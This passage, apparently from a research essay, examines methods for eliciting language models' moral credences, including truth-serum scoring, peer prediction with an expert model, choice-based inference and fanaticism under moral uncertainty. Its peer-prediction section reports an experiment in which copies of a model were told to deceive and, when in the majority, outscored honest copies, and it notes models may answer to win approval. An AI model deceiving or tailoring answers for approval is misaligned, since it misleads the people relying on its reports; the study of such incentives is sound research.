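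It is unclear how much of this came from the incentive to be honest. Rewarding only the predictions, which doesn't depend on the answer, still cut the share of changed answers by about 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full score. Three of the four other small models hardly changed on the same test. The researchers also ran each version only once, and their questions had known answers, so the study provides little evidence about moral credences.

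Prelec's theory requires all respondents to start from the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed. This is doubtful for people but plausible for the 64 copies, which are samples from the same model with the same prompt. However, the copies have no separate experiences, and their answers differ only because the model generates text partly at random. Mytsyk and colleagues treat each sampled answer as if it were a respondent's private opinion.

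This works only if the model is bad at predicting its own answers. If every sample correctly predicts that about 70% of samples will answer "wrong", both answers score near zero because each is about as common as predicted. The scoring then gives the model no incentive to answer honestly.

The score can also fail to reflect the model's credence at all. A model that gives 60% to the claim that eating meat is wrong may answer "wrong" in all 64 samples, since that is its best answer. If every sample also predicts that the others will agree, every sample scores zero. A model with a credence of 99% would get the same result.

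The wording of the prediction question causes another problem. Mytsyk and colleagues asked what percentage of *people* would answer "true", but compared the prediction with the 64 samples. Suppose a model calls eating meat wrong in 90% of its samples and correctly predicts that 40% of people would. The answer "wrong" would then score ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, and "not wrong" would score ln(0.1/0.6), or −1.79. Training would push the model to say "wrong" every time, only because its answers are more one-sided than public opinion. Researchers could avoid this by asking each copy to predict the other copies' answers.

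Models from different companies would make a more varied group, but they have learned from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weak evidence for a moral claim. If they all picked up the same prejudice from that text, they could report it honestly and score well. The shared text doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to be honest, because that incentive requires each answer to carry information about the other answers rather than about ethics.

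### Peer prediction with a separate judge

The truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score answers by how they relate to other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, drop the respondents' own predictions and have a separate model, the expert, make them. The expert estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant earns

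ln P(first answer, given second answer) − ln P(first answer).

If reading the second answer raises the expert's probability for the first answer from 50% to 70%, the second participant earns ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34. If the probability falls to 40%, the participant loses 0.22. The idea is that an honest and informative answer should help the expert predict what others say.

In theory, honesty is again the best strategy when everyone else is honest. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues told some of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B to deceive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored better when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceivers.

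The likely problem with moral questions is similar to the one posed by the group of deceivers. If most participants share a mistake, their answers can help the expert predict one another's, even if none of them intends to deceive. To test whether the method merely rewards similarity to the majority, Qiu and colleagues used models from different families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. The method still worked, but the questions in those tests had right answers for the honest models to find.

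The scores were also a poor guide to accuracy outside technical subjects. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the participants and the expert may start from more similar assumptions in scientific subjects. If so, the method would work badly in ethics. The score also covers a model's whole written reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words, so a moral essay might score well by repeating arguments that the other essays use, however much credence the model gives its conclusion.

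### Inferring a moral credence from a choice

A model's choices can provide evidence about its credence in a moral claim even if no one settles the claim. Suppose a model divides its credence between two moral theories, A and B. Eating a steak has a value of 0 under theory A and −10 under theory B. Giving up the steak has a value of −1 under both, because of the lost enjoyment. If the model's credence in B is c, the expected value of eating the steak is −10c, and the expected value of giving it up is −1. A model that maximizes expected moral value should therefore give up the steak when c is above 10%.

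If eating the steak costs 100 units on theory B, the threshold is 1%. In general, it is one divided by the cost:

| Cost of eating the steak if B is true | Credence in B above which giving it up is better |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

A model that recommends the vegetarian dish may think that eating meat is probably wrong but not seriously wrong, or that it is almost certainly fine but would be terrible if it were wrong.

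Offering more choices only partly helps. A researcher could increase the loss from giving up the steak until the model recommends eating it. If the model recommends giving it up when the loss is 3 units but not when it is 4, its credence in B multiplied by the loss from eating the steak if B is true is between 3 and 4. This fits a credence of 35% with a loss of 10, or a credence of 3.5% with a loss of 100. Further choices can determine the product more exactly, but not the two numbers separately.

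An ordinary bet separates credence from stakes because the experimenter decides what each outcome pays. A bet on rain and a bet on kidney disease can both pay one dollar, so a difference in the price a model would pay for them must come from a difference in credence. Nobody can pay out a dollar if and only if eating meat is wrong, so the model's own view of how bad eating meat would be if it were wrong has to serve as the payoff.

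Researchers could ask the model how bad eating meat would be if theory B were true. But the inferred credence would depend on another stated number. In Yamin and colleagues' medical tasks, models did poorly at describing the losses that their own decisions implied.

A choice may also reflect doubt about the facts. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. The insulin might save many lives, but only if a blockade of the country continues. A robot that rescues the patient may doubt utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, or it may accept the theory but distrust its forecast of the blockade. Szabo and Modgil propose giving a theory less weight when its evaluation of an action is unreliable. That could be a sensible way to decide, but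 an observer who read the lower weight as the robot's credence in utilitarianism would wrongly conclude that the robot doubted the theory, when it may only have doubted its forecast.

Their terminology can also mislead, because they mostly use "moral credence" to mean the share of people who support a theory. If half a population supports utilitarianism, the theory gets a credence of 0.5 even if everyone in it is certain of their own view.

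### Comparing the stakes of different theories

The steak example assumes that 10 units on theory B can be weighed against 1 unit of enjoyment. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, note that a theory's influence on the expected value depends on its units, so measuring one theory in units a million times smaller would make that theory dominate. They think some theories may have no common scale. If so, there is no fact about whether the loss on theory B is 10 or 100, and the steak choice doesn't imply any particular threshold.

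Even on a common scale, a theory with very high stakes can outweigh the others. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2024) describes a firefighting robot with time to enter only one of two rooms. A collapsed person in the room on the right will die unless the robot helps. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. A utilitarian theory favors going left, because the robot can expect to save two people instead of one. A duty-based theory favors going right, because the robot can see someone who needs rescuing.

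| | Utilitarian theory (99% credence) | Duty-based theory (1% credence) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Go right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it has only 1% credence in the theory under which it should. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism and consider it unacceptable, partly because people are unlikely to trust a robot that ignores the view most of them hold. One could reply that if duties might matter this much, a 1% chance that they do is worth taking seriously, as a 1% chance of an explosion would be.

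Fanaticism also makes the choice nearly useless for measuring a credence. With these numbers, the robot goes right whenever its credence in the duty-based theory is above 1 in 9,001, or about 0.011%. An observer who sees the robot go right can't tell whether it is nearly certain of that theory or gives the theory almost no credence.

Several proposals limit the influence of high stakes. Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to be proportional to its credence, whatever its units. One way is to rescale the theories' values to have the same variance. If we rescale using the robot's decision alone, each theory has the same gap between its better and worse option, so the robot follows the theory with more credence. Szabo and colleagues suggest choosing the action with the highest median value, with each theory weighted by its credence. With only two theories, this rule also follows the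 one with more than half the credence.

| How the robot combines the theories | Credence in the duty-based theory above which it goes right |
|---|---|
| Expected value, with the numbers above | 0.011% |
| Expected value, with the duty-based numbers divided by 1,000 | 10% |
| Equal variance | 50% |
| Highest median | 50% |

Szabo and colleagues object that these repairs can't simply normalize away the difference in scale, because more is at stake under some theories than others. Equalizing the two theories within a single decision would also give a theory as much influence over a trivial matter as over a death. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid the second problem by equalizing the variance over all the situations an agent might face, so that a theory still has more influence where it assigns higher stakes. But the result then depends on which situations the agent expects.

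This dispute affects measurement whichever side is right, because the same choice of room can imply a credence above 0.011% or above 50%, depending on the rule the robot follows. A language model may follow none of these rules, or use different ones in different conversations.

### Choices between lotteries

Another way to study a model's values is to offer it choices between certain outcomes and outcomes with a known probability. Suppose a model is indifferent between sparing 1,000 chickens for certain and a 20% chance of saving one person's life. If saving the person has a value of 1 and doing nothing has a value of 0, sparing the chickens has a value of 0.2. With enough choices like this, a researcher can put many outcomes on one scale. Yamin and colleagues use a similar idea to estimate how models weigh missed diagnoses against false alarms.

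This lottery measures how strongly the model prefers to spare the chickens, not its credence in a moral claim. The researcher supplied the 20% probability. The model might be certain that a chicken's life is worth 1/5,000 of a person's. Or it might have a credence of 20% that a chicken's life is worth 1/1,000 of a person's, and 80% that it is worth nothing. The 1,000 chickens have an expected value of 0.2 of a person's life in both cases, so a model that maximizes expected value would make the same choices in every lottery of this kind.

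The results can be unreliable even as measures of preference. A model forced to choose between two outcomes will pick one even if it has no settled preference, and Scherrer and colleagues found that some small models changed their moral choices when the options were reordered. Researchers should at least reverse the options and reword the question before they treat a choice as evidence of a value. A model might also give an answer because people are likely to approve of it.

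A conditional version of the lottery might separate the credence from the stakes. The researcher would tell the model to assume that animals matter morally, without saying how much, and then offer the same choices. The model that is certain about the chickens should still value sparing 1,000 of them at 0.2, since it already accepts the assumption. The uncertain model should now value sparing them at 1. Dividing the original 0.2 by these figures gives credences of 100% and 20% that animals matter, assuming that saving a person is worth the same either way. The test works only if models can reason from a moral view they have just been asked to assume, and Yamin and colleagues found them poor at adopting even simple costs from a prompt.
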